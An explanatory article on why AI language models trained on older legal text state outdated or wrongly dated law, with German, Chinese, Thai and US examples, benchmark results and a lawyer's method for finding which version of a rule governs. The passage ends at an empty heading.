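# How AI models trained on past law can follow law that keeps changing

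## Why a trained model and the law drift apart

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about tenancies, taxes, dismissals and court deadlines. Most of what a model can state about the law comes from training text that its developer collected up to some date. Legislatures, agencies and courts keep changing the law after that date, but the model does not change with it. The model can then give a fluent answer that cites a real provision but is wrong because the provision's wording has since changed.

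### What training stores

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out close to random. During training, the developer's software runs the model over passage after passage of text. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the sum

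−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

as small as possible, where x_t is the token at position t.

Training on a statute such as the German Civil Code makes a model more likely to continue certain phrases in certain ways. This tendency is spread across parameters the model also uses for everything else it does. The model has no separate, dated copy of the statute, so nobody can remove a repealed section by deleting an entry.

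The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains nothing. Developers usually publish one, but coverage can decline before that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models to find when their answers became sharply worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Some of the first drop comes from the model declining to answer more often, but its training text still seems to cover the last two years before the official cutoff less well than earlier years. A model's own account of its cutoff can also be unreliable. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than both the developer's date and the measured one. A one-word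 amendment to a tenancy statute gets far less coverage than the news events in the test, so training text may well cover legal changes from the years just before the cutoff even less.

Within the training text, old law also has an advantage of numbers. Suppose the words "the tenant must declare the objection" appear many times, followed n_old times by "in writing" and n_new times by "in text form", with nothing nearby to tell the two groups apart. If p is the probability that the model gives to the old wording, these passages contribute

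−n_old log p − n_new log(1 − p)

to the sum above, which is smallest at p = n_old / (n_old + n_new). With 95 old copies and 5 new ones, the best prediction by the standard of training is the old wording, at 95 percent. Real text is messier than this. A date in the surrounding words shifts the odds, and developers filter their data and train further on selected material. But the basic pull is towards the commoner wording, and for a long-standing rule that is usually the older one.

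The web holds many old copies of laws. A database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has an English translation of the *German Civil Code* from Gesetze im Internet, the German government's law site, with amendments up to August 2021. The World Intellectual Property Organization hosts a translation from the same site that stops at October 2013. Another site has an excerpt from Forrester, Goren and Ilgen's *The German Civil Code* (1975), though with a warning that some sections may have changed. Many such pages end up in training data. Pęzik and colleagues describe earlier work that found outdated pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, and duplicates that developers had failed to remove. Both made models' effective cutoffs differ from their stated ones.

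### Adding information after training

Developers train models further on newer text, but major updates are rare, partly because new training can make a model worse at things it already does well. It is cheaper for an operator, the business that deploys the model in a product, to include newer information in the text given to the model, since the model's answer depends on that text as well as on its parameters.

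An operator can give a model current information in the system prompt, a standing text placed ahead of every conversation. It can include today's date (which the model otherwise has no way to get), the country whose law matters, or the wording of a particular rule. The other method is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents, such as a statute database or the open web, and pastes the best matches into the model's input. The model then answers from them.

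A system prompt can hold a few rules but hardly a whole legal system. Retrieval works only if the model runs a search and finds the right text, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that models with search tools may fail to recognise that a question is time-sensitive. For example, a tenant who asks whether an email counts gives no hint that the rule is new. The search may also return an old copy of the rule.

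### How the law changes

A statute is enacted when a legislature passes it and, in most countries, a head of state signs it and an official gazette publishes it. It has legal effect only from its commencement, the date it comes into force. Commencement can come long after enactment, and different parts of a statute can commence on different dates.

Parts of Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act take effect on different dates, so until 2030 there is no single answer to whether the act is in force. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 26 September 2024, and the chamber of state governments consented on 18 October, according to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024). The federal president signed it on 23 October, and the law gazette published it on 29 October. Under Article 74 of the published text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*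 (2024), most of the act came into force on the first day of the next quarter, 1 January 2025. But one item took effect retroactively from 1 January 2024, others started on various dates in between, and the last will start on 1 January 2030.

Most new statutes are amendments, which change the wording of existing provisions. Each wording has a validity period, the dates during which it was in force. Legislatures often publish amendments as editing instructions. For example, the text before the Bundesrat (2024) changes the tenant's objection in section 574b of the Civil Code with a single line, which replaces the word "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform". It does not give the new section in full. Someone has to apply the edit to the old text, and until other sites do the same, the complete copies in circulation have the old wording.

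Amendments also renumber provisions. The same act gave section 556 a new paragraph 4 on a tenant's right to see the receipts behind a bill for running costs, and the old paragraph 4 became paragraph 5. So "section 556(4)" refers to one rule in a 2023 commentary and another in a 2025 judgment.

Law ends by repeal or by expiry. The 2024 statute repealed, among other things, a law on coal subsidies and an East German ordinance of March 1990 on craft cooperatives that the reunification treaty had kept in force. Other rules expire without anyone acting. The Bundestag's tenancy bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (2026), would let state governments designate, for at most five years at a time, areas where a cap on index-linked rent increases applies. A designation would then lapse unless the state made a new one.

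Those designations would be regulations, which government departments and agencies make under powers granted by statute. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule with its own effective date. The agency can later amend or withdraw the rule by a similar process, and a court can set it aside. As a result, a model's training data can include a great deal of official-looking text, in proposals and drafts, that never had legal force.

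Court decisions change the law too, most of all in common-law countries such as the United States and England. There a higher court's decision is binding precedent, which means lower courts must apply the legal rule on which it rested. German courts mostly follow their high courts without a formal duty to do so, though rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court do bind them. A higher court reverses a decision when it overturns the result on appeal in the same case, while a court overrules a decision when it rejects the decision's legal rule in a later case. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The overruling did not change the text of the *Chevron* opinion or of the judgments and textbooks that had relied on it for four decades.

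Official numbering shows roughly how fast German federal law changes. The 2024 act was number 323 that year in Part I of the Bundesgesetzblatt, which publishes federal statutes and regulations. That is slightly more than one item a day by the end of October. A statute of 29 March 2026 that amended the Civil Code was number 83 that year, which is about the same rate. Many items are minor, but the 2024 act alone had 73 articles that changed or repealed other laws, and the count excludes state law, EU law and court decisions.

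### An email of February 2025

The change to section 574b is a good test because it is small and reverses the answer to an ordinary question. The facts come from a hypothetical case in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of such errors. On 10 February 2025, a landlord gives a tenant ordinary notice to leave. The tenant cannot find another flat and emails an objection on grounds of hardship on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is void because no hand-signed letter arrived. The question is whether the landlord is right.

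A model with a training cutoff in the middle of 2024 and no retrieval was trained on many copies of the old section 574b and at most some drafts of the new one. It would probably answer that a tenant's emailed objection is void and the landlord is right, because section 574b requires the tenant to object in writing. Under section 126, which Hochschule Schmalkalden's *Vortrag Schriftform* (2024) reproduces, writing means a document that its author signs by hand. A qualified electronic signature can often replace the handwritten one, but an ordinary email has neither.

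For an email of February 2024 every step of that would be correct. For February 2025 the opening step is false and the conclusion falls with it. The legal publisher Haufe confirms that text form has been enough since 1 January 2025. Section 126b, in the wording that the law firm Redeker sets out, defines text form as a legible declaration that names its author, on a durable medium. An email meets that definition, so the tenant's objection was formally valid. (Whether the hardship is great enough is a separate question.)

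A later cutoff does not necessarily solve this problem. The text of a talk by Siegmund (2025), on the site of the German tenants' association, describes the written-form rule as currently in force and text form as sufficient in future. That was accurate in the last months of 2024 but became outdated on 1 January 2025, and the page still contains the word for "currently". When a model is trained on pages like this, its training data includes the new rule but describes it as not yet law.

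The 2024 act did not change section 568, which still requires the landlord's own notice to be in written form, so a model cannot assume that email is now acceptable in all tenancy matters.

The wrong answer can harm both landlords and tenants. A landlord who relies on it may bring an eviction case based on a defect that does not exist, and a tenant may give up and move out. A more careful tenant who also sends a signed letter loses only the postage, provided the letter arrives in time. The landlord can refuse to continue the lease if the objection arrives less than two months before the lease ends, unless the landlord failed to tell the tenant in good time about the right to object.

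### Three kinds of error

Inventing law means stating a rule or citing a decision that never existed. A model would do this if it told the tenant that "section 574d" allows objections by email, because the lettered sections end at 574c. Anyone who looked up the citation would find that it doesn't exist. Lawyers have submitted briefs containing such inventions, and courts have fined them for it.

The error in the tenant's case is a stale answer, meaning one that applies a rule that changed after the model's training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues give an example from workplace safety. They asked Llama 3.1, whose knowledge seems to end around October 2023, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a factory worker's blood called for action. EU rules of February 2024 had made 15 the limit, but the model relied on outdated American standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt. Because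 it also used American rather than EU rules, the example doesn't isolate the effect of stale knowledge. Stale answers are harder to catch than invented ones, since the provision exists and a quick search may seem to confirm it. For example, *Leases for residential space*, an English version of the tenancy rules on a free law site, still had the tenant objecting "in writing" after that rule had changed.

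The opposite error is to apply today's law to earlier facts, and a tendency to make it is called newer-law bias. Suppose the tenant had sent the email on 20 November 2024 instead. The governing version, meaning the wording that applies to those facts, would then be the old one, and the email would not be enough. A model that answered "text form suffices" would quote the current law correctly but get the case wrong. Prior and colleagues give a criminal example with more at stake. In March 2017, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a driver who seemed drunk, and deliberately did not ask the judge on duty. The order was unlawful. It would have been lawful under a rule that came into force on 24 August 2017, which lets police order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases.

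Checking a model's answer against an up-to-date official text catches made-up law and usually outdated law. But when the model has wrongly applied current law to past events, the check makes matters worse because the current text supports the mistake. The check has to start with the law in force when the events happened. Even that law may not apply, since legislatures sometimes extend new rules to earlier events or keep old ones in force for existing contracts.

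## How often models state outdated law

There is no general figure for how often AI models state outdated law, and most tests of legal AI could not produce one. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which presents a test built on Thai court decisions, reviews 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with answer keys, used to score models. In 44 of the 53, the answer key cites statutes. Only 10 give a full date for every item, only 9 record which version of a statute the answer relies on, and by the paper's count none grades a model on which version it uses.

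"None" is slightly too strong, because two of the nine, CLAW and LexKairos, score models on the wording or the name of a dated version. But a model could pass both and still apply the wrong version to a case. Among the others, LegalSearch-R1 covers searching for law, TALD-Bench covers Chinese judgments before and after the 2021 Civil Code, and the German questions by Prior and colleagues partly record the version.

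What exists, then, is a handful of partial measurements, and each of them misses something.

### Reciting a provision as of a date

The most direct method is to ask a model for the text of the law. For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took all 306 of China's national statutes from the official database, along with the earlier versions it holds, for a total of 424 versions. They split these into 64,849 entries, down to single subparagraphs, and gave ten models two tasks. In the first, the model sees the text of a provision and the year of the version, and has to give the provision's number. In the second, it sees the number and a date, and has to recite the text.

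The best model on the numbering task, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close, at 56.1 and 55.8 percent. The next best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, scored only 24.1 percent, and all six American models scored below that. When models also had to give the right paragraph within the article, average accuracy fell to about a third of the article-level figure.

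The study doesn't report how much of this failure comes from outdated law. Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's models "frequently cite repealed or hallucinated provisions", but they do not count the repealed provisions separately from the invented ones. Many of the errors they describe have nothing to do with dates, such as text from a neighbouring article or a refusal to answer, so the missing 41 percent does not measure how often the models state outdated law.

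In some of the worked examples, models give the wrong version of a law. DeepSeek-R1 was asked for Article 43(3) of the Civil Procedure Law as of June 2017, which deals with judges who take bribes. It instead recited a passage from a much older Article 43 about challenging a decision on a judge's recusal.

Web search did not reliably help. In one trial, the question was what Article 82 of the Securities Law provided on 31 August 2014. The correct answer is a single sentence forbidding the trading of securities with misappropriated public funds. DeepSeek-R1 found a web page dated December 1998, noted the date in its reasoning, concluded that two other pages supported it, and gave the 1998 text on takeover bids, which had become Article 89 in 2005. Doubao made a similar error with Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law. It correctly worked out that the 2014 revision applied, but gave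 the 1989 text of Article 11, which by then was Article 12. The renumbered paragraphs of section 556 in Germany pose the same problem. Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

Recall is also an odd thing to test, since lawyers look statutes up. An "I don't know" answer, which OpenAI's o1 often gave, scores no better than made-up text. Small amendments also barely affect the scores for recited text. One of these scores, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order (gaps allowed), divides its length by the length of each text, and combines the two fractions. If a model recites a twenty-word sentence with one outdated word, both fractions are 19/20 and the score is 0.95. The old wording of the German tenancy rule, with "schriftlich" in it, would get an almost perfect score.

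### Naming the version in force

A different approach leaves out the text and tests models only on a law's dates. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, gave eight models nine tasks on Chinese law. In three of them, the model has to give the date a version of a statute took effect, say whether a version was in force on a certain day, or name the version that was. Most of the others concern the facts of cases, for example putting four events from a judgment in order.

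The strongest models did very well on the facts and much worse on the statutes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which DeepSeek-R1 always does.

| Model | Ordering events | Was this version in force? | When did it take effect? | Which version was in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 66.9 | 78.6 | 60.0 |
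| GPT-5.4, thinking | 98.2 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0 | 64.2 | 87.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 98.2 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 77.7 | 47.6 |

Thinking helps most on the yes-or-no question, raising scores by 24 points for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini. This makes sense because the question can be answered in steps, by recalling when the version began and ended and then comparing the dates. The scores without thinking are poor, since guessing would get about half of these questions right.

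Accuracy at naming the version stays near 60 percent with or without thinking, but some of the errors may not reflect outdated law. An amended Chinese statute carries the amendment in its title, as in "Arbitration Law (2009 Amendment)", while the original has the bare name. Li and colleagues mark an answer wrong if this label is missing or imprecise. On average, 85 percent of the errors were label errors, in which the model named the right statute but not the right version. For GPT-5.4 without thinking, about 60 percent of the label errors were omissions, in which the model gave only the statute's name. It may have treated the original version as the one in force, or it may have ignored the instruction to give the version. If every omission were harmless, its score would rise from 60 to roughly 80 percent.

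GPT-5.4 may not have known the labels it left out. With thinking switched on, omissions fell to 30 percent of its label errors, but invented labels rose from 8 to 19 percent, and its overall score fell slightly. If the model had known the labels and only forgotten to write them, thinking should have raised its score.

A model could get a perfect score on this test without knowing what that version of the law says. For example, it might name the amending act correctly but be unable to tell a tenant whether an email counts.

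### Counting dead citations

Case law needs another method, because the text of a decision such as *Chevron* doesn't change when a court overrules it. Lawyers call a decision "good law" if they can still rely on it. A dead-law citation points to a real decision or provision that a court or legislature has since overruled, vacated (wiped out) or repealed.

Eric Swidey, of the American company Third Wave Systems, posted an audit of such citations on the research archive Zenodo in May 2026. He put the same legal questions to Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and collected 805 citations from their answers. He could confirm that 441 of them exist in CourtListener, a public database of American court opinions. AI models from two different families then read the later opinions that cite each of these cases and classified how those opinions treated it. They classified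 30 of the 441 citations, or 6.8 percent, as dead law, and disagreed on another 17. The rate ranged from 5.8 to 7.9 percent across the four tested models, and three of them cited dead law more often than they invented citations.

A rate of 6.8 percent sounds tolerable until one thinks about a whole brief. If each citation has the same independent chance of being dead, the chance that ten citations include at least one dead one is

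1 − (1 − 0.068)^10 ≈ 0.505,

or about half.

This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that dead cases are spread independently, when they cluster in areas of law that have recently changed sharply. In the Thai data of Akarajaradwong and colleagues, items contain about 5.5 citations each, and some 35 percent of the citations point to sections that have since changed. If those changes were spread independently, they would affect around 91 percent of items, but the actual share is 71 percent. Part of the gap arises because some items have more citations than others. If dead law in America follows the same pattern, fewer than half of ten-citation briefs would contain any, and the affected briefs would contain more of it than independence implies.

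The 6.8 percent figure is less certain than the arithmetic based on it because the sample is small. Treating the 441 citations as a random sample gives a range from about 5 to 9.5 percent. If the confirmed citations were split evenly among the four models, the best and worst models would differ by two or three citations. Swidey also reports that Grok-3 had the fewest invented cases and the most dead ones, but with four models, that could easily be chance.

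Many of the 364 citations that he could not confirm are presumably real cases that the database lacks or that the matching missed. They are not all inventions, because he puts Grok-3's rate of invention at zero and that of two other models below their dead-law rates. If none of the 364 were dead, the rate over all 805 citations would be 3.7 percent, but if they were older or more obscure than the rest, it could be higher than 6.8 percent.

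His definition of dead is also broad. It covers authority "otherwise negatively treated", which could include decisions that a later court criticised but left standing. This raises the figure. However, counting all 17 disputed citations as dead would raise it further, to 10.7 percent.

The biggest gap is that Swidey tested the classification only on 64 Supreme Court decisions already known to be overruled. The first stage caught 96.9 percent of them, and the full procedure caught or flagged them all, so it rarely misses an overruled case, at least a famous one. But this test can't show how often the procedure wrongly classifies good law as bad. More than 400 of the 441 citations were probably still good law. If the procedure misclassified 3 percent of those, they would account for about a dozen of the 30.

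Models can mistake outdated law for current law. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether they can tell the difference, using 239 real citations labeled by experts. It introduces a measure based on the severity of each error, because plain accuracy treats every misclassification alike. *Do LLMs Truly “Understand” When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) also tests whether models recognize overrulings, rather than assuming that they can.

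Swidey works for a company, and his paper argues that dead citations carry a greater malpractice risk than invented ones and draws lessons for firms buying legal AI. That doesn't justify dismissing his count, but it is a reason to want another in which lawyers classify the cases. Until then, a fair reading is that dead citations make up between a few percent and a tenth of the real cases these models cite.

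### Following a change in the law

Outdated law can also affect a model's predictions, even if the model never quotes a provision. In legal judgment prediction, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts the outcome. A model trained on decisions made under the old law may keep predicting the outcomes that law would have produced.

Testing whether a model follows a newly revised statute is difficult because there are few decided cases to check its answers against. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented revisions. It breaks an article of law into six parts: who acts, what they do, to what or whom, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions (such as intent) and the sentence. Its 31 kinds of revision widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove conditions, or change the penalty. This approach, which software engineers call metamorphic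 testing, requires knowing only how a judgment should change when the law changes, not the correct judgment in each case.

Suppose a legislature raises the value at which theft becomes a crime from 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Someone who stole 2,000 yuan should no longer be convicted, but someone who stole 5,000 still should be.

The five models that Han and colleagues tested were reliable where the outcome should stay the same but struggled badly where it should change. Their success on the no-change cases is weak evidence that they applied the revised law, because a model that ignored the revision entirely would also pass those tests. Language models adapted better only when the revision altered the length of the sentence, where the new law more or less states the new answer. All the models did better when the change was explicit than when the same change was worded differently. Han and colleagues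 suspect that the models match keywords rather than follow the meaning.

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests baseline neural models on Ukrainian court rulings from three periods. "Concept drift" is the machine learning term for a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Using real rulings makes the test more realistic than LawShift, which uses invented revisions, but also makes the results harder to interpret. The courts may get different kinds of cases and write their judgments differently from one period to the next, so a fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to new statutes alone.

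### What the wrong version costs

A model can use the wrong version of a law and still get the case right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much using the wrong version worsens results. Their benchmark has 1,670 items taken from Thai court decisions. For every section the court relied on, it includes both the text in force on the day of the decision and the text in force in September 2026.

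In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the 1999 section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that applies the current section to this case would wrongly award the sister the money.

The researchers gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the right sections, once in the old version and once in the current one. A panel of three AI judges then graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric. When the legislature had amended the law, the models scored 0.25 points lower on average with the current text than with the old text. When it had repealed the law, leaving no current text to read, they scored 0.79 points lower. On control items whose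 law had not changed, the difference was 0.01.

The small average loss of a quarter of a point combines two very different groups of amended items. In 331 items only the wording had changed, and the current text did no harm. For example, the rule on dividing property after a divorce now refers to "each" spouse instead of the man and the woman, but the shares are still equal. In the other 428 items the rule itself had changed, and the loss was 0.45. Even a small edit can change a rule. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections", but since 1999 it has mentioned only section 115, so buyers affected by section 114 are no longer protected.

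The errors mainly affected the models' reasoning. With the correct old text, the models agreed with the court's verdict only 1.6 percentage points more often on amended law and 4.5 points more often on repealed law. A test that recorded only which side won would have missed most of the effect, as would one that checked only section numbers, since an amended section usually keeps its number.

Strictly speaking this is the price of newer-law bias, and the price of a stale answer need not be the same.

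The version of the law matters more often in older cases. Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, 50.7 percent cite law that has since changed. The share is 67.1 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the collection go back to 1935, and 23.3 percent for a specialised appeal court with decisions only since 2016. Somebody with a new dispute is therefore much less exposed to outdated law than somebody researching old judgments, but is still at risk, since half of the Supreme Court cases from the 2010s cited a section that was rewritten within five years.

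### Benchmarks that go out of date

An answer key to legal questions also reflects the law on a particular date. The Thai team built its earlier benchmark, NitiBench, on the statutes of 2024. The team found that two years later, 2.3 percent of the citations in the benchmark's main part no longer matched the law. One of them is section 1435 of the Civil and Commercial Code, on the minimum age for marriage, which the marriage equality act changed in 2025.

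The scoring for such an item marks the old age as correct and the new age as wrong. If each stale citation spoils one answer, a perfectly up-to-date model could score at most 97.7 percent, and a better-informed model may rank below a worse-informed one. With 2.3 percent of items affected, this would matter only when models' scores are close, but close scores are common on legal benchmarks.

The share of outdated answers in LawBench, a widely used Chinese benchmark from September 2023, is unknown and hard to work out because of the benchmark's design. The audit of 53 benchmarks found that LawBench gives no dates for its items, no statute versions and no overall date for the law it covers. Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about its questions. China adopted a revised Company Law three months after LawBench appeared. An undated request for the text of an amended article now has two defensible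 answers, and an answer key written in September 2023 can contain only the older one.

Researchers still use LawBench. *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on it for a range of recent models. The paper's own model comes first with 60.95, about one point ahead of the next, so a few outdated answers in the key could change the order. On the part that tests memorised law, ByteDance's small Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini scores 69.19 and the larger Pro version only 45.06, although the Pro version is well ahead on the memorisation part of another benchmark, LexEval. Perhaps the larger model's answers reflect newer law than the key, but refusals or badly formatted answers seem at least as likely to explain the gap. The benchmark has no dates, so the scores cannot show which explanation is right.

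One remedy is to use only questions whose law has not changed. NitiBench's tax section did this by using rulings from after 2021. None of its questions are outdated, but there are only 50 of them. The alternative is to date every item and keep the old text next to the new, as NitiBench+ does. Not all newer benchmarks do this. According to the same audit, CALRK-Bench, a Korean benchmark from 2026, gives only partial dates and no statute versions, so its answers could also become outdated without anyone noticing.

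### Newer models

All the models in the CLAW study and all four in Swidey's main count now have successors. CLAW tested the oldest models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families have succeeded GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both LexKairos and Swidey used.

The successors are better at legal research in general. On questions about American administrative and regulatory law, Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 65, compared with 45 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 55, compared with 44 for Sonnet 4.6. But a model can get better at finding relevant cases without getting better at recognizing which ones are no longer good law.

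NitiBench+ covers current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and three versions of Gemini 4. The best of the 33 models on its leaderboard scores 7.78 out of 10 when it can search the statutes. In that setting, the researchers' software filters the statutes by date before the model sees them, so the score measures how well a model applies the right version after the software has selected it.

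The limited evidence available does not show that stronger models cite less dead law. Swidey also tested Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship, and found that 6.1 percent of its citations were dead. That rate is within the range of the four cheaper models, although Swidey takes it as a sign that capability reduces the problem. Repeating his audit on current models with lawyers as the judges would take only about 110 hours of work, at 15 minutes for each of 441 citations.

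## Working out which version of a rule governs the facts

A model could know every version of a statute, with the correct dates, and still apply the wrong one. The tenant's email was an easy case because a single event mattered and the law of that day applied to it. Other disputes stretch over several dates, and legislatures and courts have made exceptions. A lawyer can work through them in five steps:

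1. Find the event on which the legal question turns, and its date.
2. List the versions of the rule with their validity periods, and note which one was in force on that date.
3. Look for a transitional clause, which sets out the cases a new version covers, or a savings clause, which preserves an old rule for some purposes after its repeal.
4. If there is no such clause, apply the legal system's general rules on retroactivity (the application of new law to earlier events) and their exceptions.
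5. Check whether the rule had an end date, and whether the legislature later moved it.

### Finding the event that counts

In one of the German test cases by Prior and colleagues, an auditor approves the accounts of a large company without reservation on 10 March 2020, having negligently overlooked serious irregularities. The company later loses €1.2 million as a result and wants all of it back. Section 323 of the Commercial Code caps what an auditor owes for negligence. For an unlisted company like this one, the cap was €1 million in March 2020 and is €1.5 million today.

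The case has at least three dates: the day of the audit opinion, the day of the loss and the day of the claim. The version of section 323 in force on the day of the opinion applies, because that is when the auditor breached the duty. The company can therefore recover €1 million of its €1.2 million loss. This seems fair, since auditors set their fees and buy insurance based on the cap in force at the time. A model that applied today's section 323 would award the full €1.2 million.

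For other rules, a different event determines which version applies. In an inheritance case it is usually the death, and when the question is whether a declaration could be made by email, it is usually the sending of the declaration. Using the date of the judgment instead can give the wrong text if the law changed between the events and the ruling. NitiBench+, the Thai benchmark, runs this risk because it pairs each case with the law in force on the day of the decision.

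### Clauses that override the dates

Even if a model has identified the right event and has every version of the rule, the version in force on that date may not be the one that governs. In July 2015 Germany amended seven sections of its Stock Corporation Act. Under the transitional clause (*Übergangsregelungen zum Bilanzrichtlinie-Umsetzungsgesetz*, reproduced on the law site gesetze.legal), the new wording first applies to accounts for financial years that begin after 31 December 2015. The wording in force until 22 July 2015 still applies to earlier years. A company that closed its 2015 accounts in March 2016 therefore had to use wording that had been replaced eight months earlier. Software that filtered a statute database for the law in force in March 2016 would have retrieved the wrong version.

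Some clauses specify only when the new wording first applies. Under one clause in Lexmea's *Einführungsgesetz zum Handelsgesetzbuch*, for example, the 2019 wording of two provisions first applies to the financial year beginning after 31 December 2018. The reader has to infer that the old wording still governs earlier years.

The higher cap for auditors, introduced by a reform in 2021, also has transitional rules. They are in Article 86 of the Introductory Act to the Commercial Code, which has its own chapter in a commentary published by Nomos. These rules could decide a case about an audit done around the time of the change, but for an opinion signed more than a year before the reform, they would matter only if the legislature had made the higher cap retroactive. The German auditors' chamber, WPK (2021), published an article in its magazine on when the higher caps apply to audits that refer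 to section 323.

Transitional clauses are usually outside the provision they affect, often in a separate introductory act, so a model given only the text of section 323, even every version of it, cannot carry out the third step.

The general federal savings clause, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), provides that repealing a statute does not cancel any penalty or liability already incurred under it, unless the repealing act expressly provides otherwise. Courts treat the old statute as still in force when enforcing that liability. Suppose a company violates a federal statute in January, Congress repeals the statute in June, and the company asks a chatbot in December whether it can still be penalized. Answering only that the law no longer exists would be accurate but could be dangerously bad advice, because the company may still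 be liable for the January violation.

### When the legislature left no instructions

The leading American case on statutes without such a clause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf quit her job at a Texas plant in January 1986 after a colleague harassed her. A trial court found the harassment unlawful but not severe enough to justify her quitting, which left her with no remedy under the law of the time. While her appeal was pending, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 became law. It allowed victims of intentional discrimination to claim damages and demand a jury.

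The Court first asked whether Congress had expressly stated which cases the new act covered. Congress had provided only that the act would take effect upon enactment, which does not settle which events it governs. The president had vetoed an earlier bill containing an explicit clause for pending cases, and Congress left that clause out of the 1991 act.

If Congress has not expressly said when a new provision applies, courts ask whether applying it would have retroactive effect. Under *Landgraf*, it would if it impaired rights a party had when acting, increased a party's liability for past conduct, or imposed new duties on completed transactions. If so, courts presume that the provision does not apply, unless Congress clearly intended it to.

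New law can often apply to old disputes without having retroactive effect. A court deciding whether to order someone to stop doing something uses current law, because the order governs future conduct. Changes to the rules on which court may hear a case usually apply at once, as do many changes in procedure.

The justices then considered each part of the new section separately. The right to a jury was procedural, so on its own it would have applied to any trial after the act took effect. Punitive damages, which resemble a criminal penalty, clearly could not apply to past conduct. Compensatory damages were a harder question, since harassment was already unlawful in 1986 and employers could hardly complain of a lack of warning. But these damages would still have added a new liability for past conduct, so they did not apply either. Because the jury right came only with a claim for damages, it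 was also unavailable, and Landgraf lost.

Two sentences in the same section can cover different sets of cases even when they take effect on the same date. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, accepted that any such test "will leave room for disagreement in hard cases".

Criminal law has stricter rules. The US Constitution forbids laws that punish people for acts that were legal at the time, and Article 103 of the German Basic Law contains a similar ban. But if the law becomes milder, many countries let the defendant benefit. Under section 2 of the German Criminal Code, a court applies the mildest version when the law changes between the act and the judgment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to a lighter penalty introduced after the offence.

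Which version of a rule applies can depend on the country as well as the dates. In the earlier example, a legislature raises the threshold for theft from 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Under a milder-law rule, someone who stole 2,000 yuan before the change and is tried after it would not be convicted. American federal law starts from the opposite position and applies the old version by default. The common law once treated the repeal of a penalty as ending punishment for earlier acts, as the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Landgraf*, but Congress reversed that with the general savings statute.

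China's Civil Code replaced nine earlier statutes on 1 January 2021. Three days before, the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on which disputes the Code would govern. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main rules. Under Article 1, the earlier law still governs disputes that arise from facts that predate the Code. The Code applies instead where it better protects the parties' rights (Article 2) or where it adds a rule on a point the old law did not cover (Article 3). Under Article 4, a judge may use the Code's more detailed provisions to explain a decision that the old law still governs.

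Some contracts were signed before the Code took effect but performed partly afterward. Under Article 20, the Code governs disputes about the later performance. In a lawsuit over a lease signed in 2019, the rent for 2020 and the rent for 2022 could fall under different statutes.

A rule that protects one party better often protects the other less, so applying Article 2 takes legal judgment that a list of dates can't replace.

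### Court decisions reach backwards

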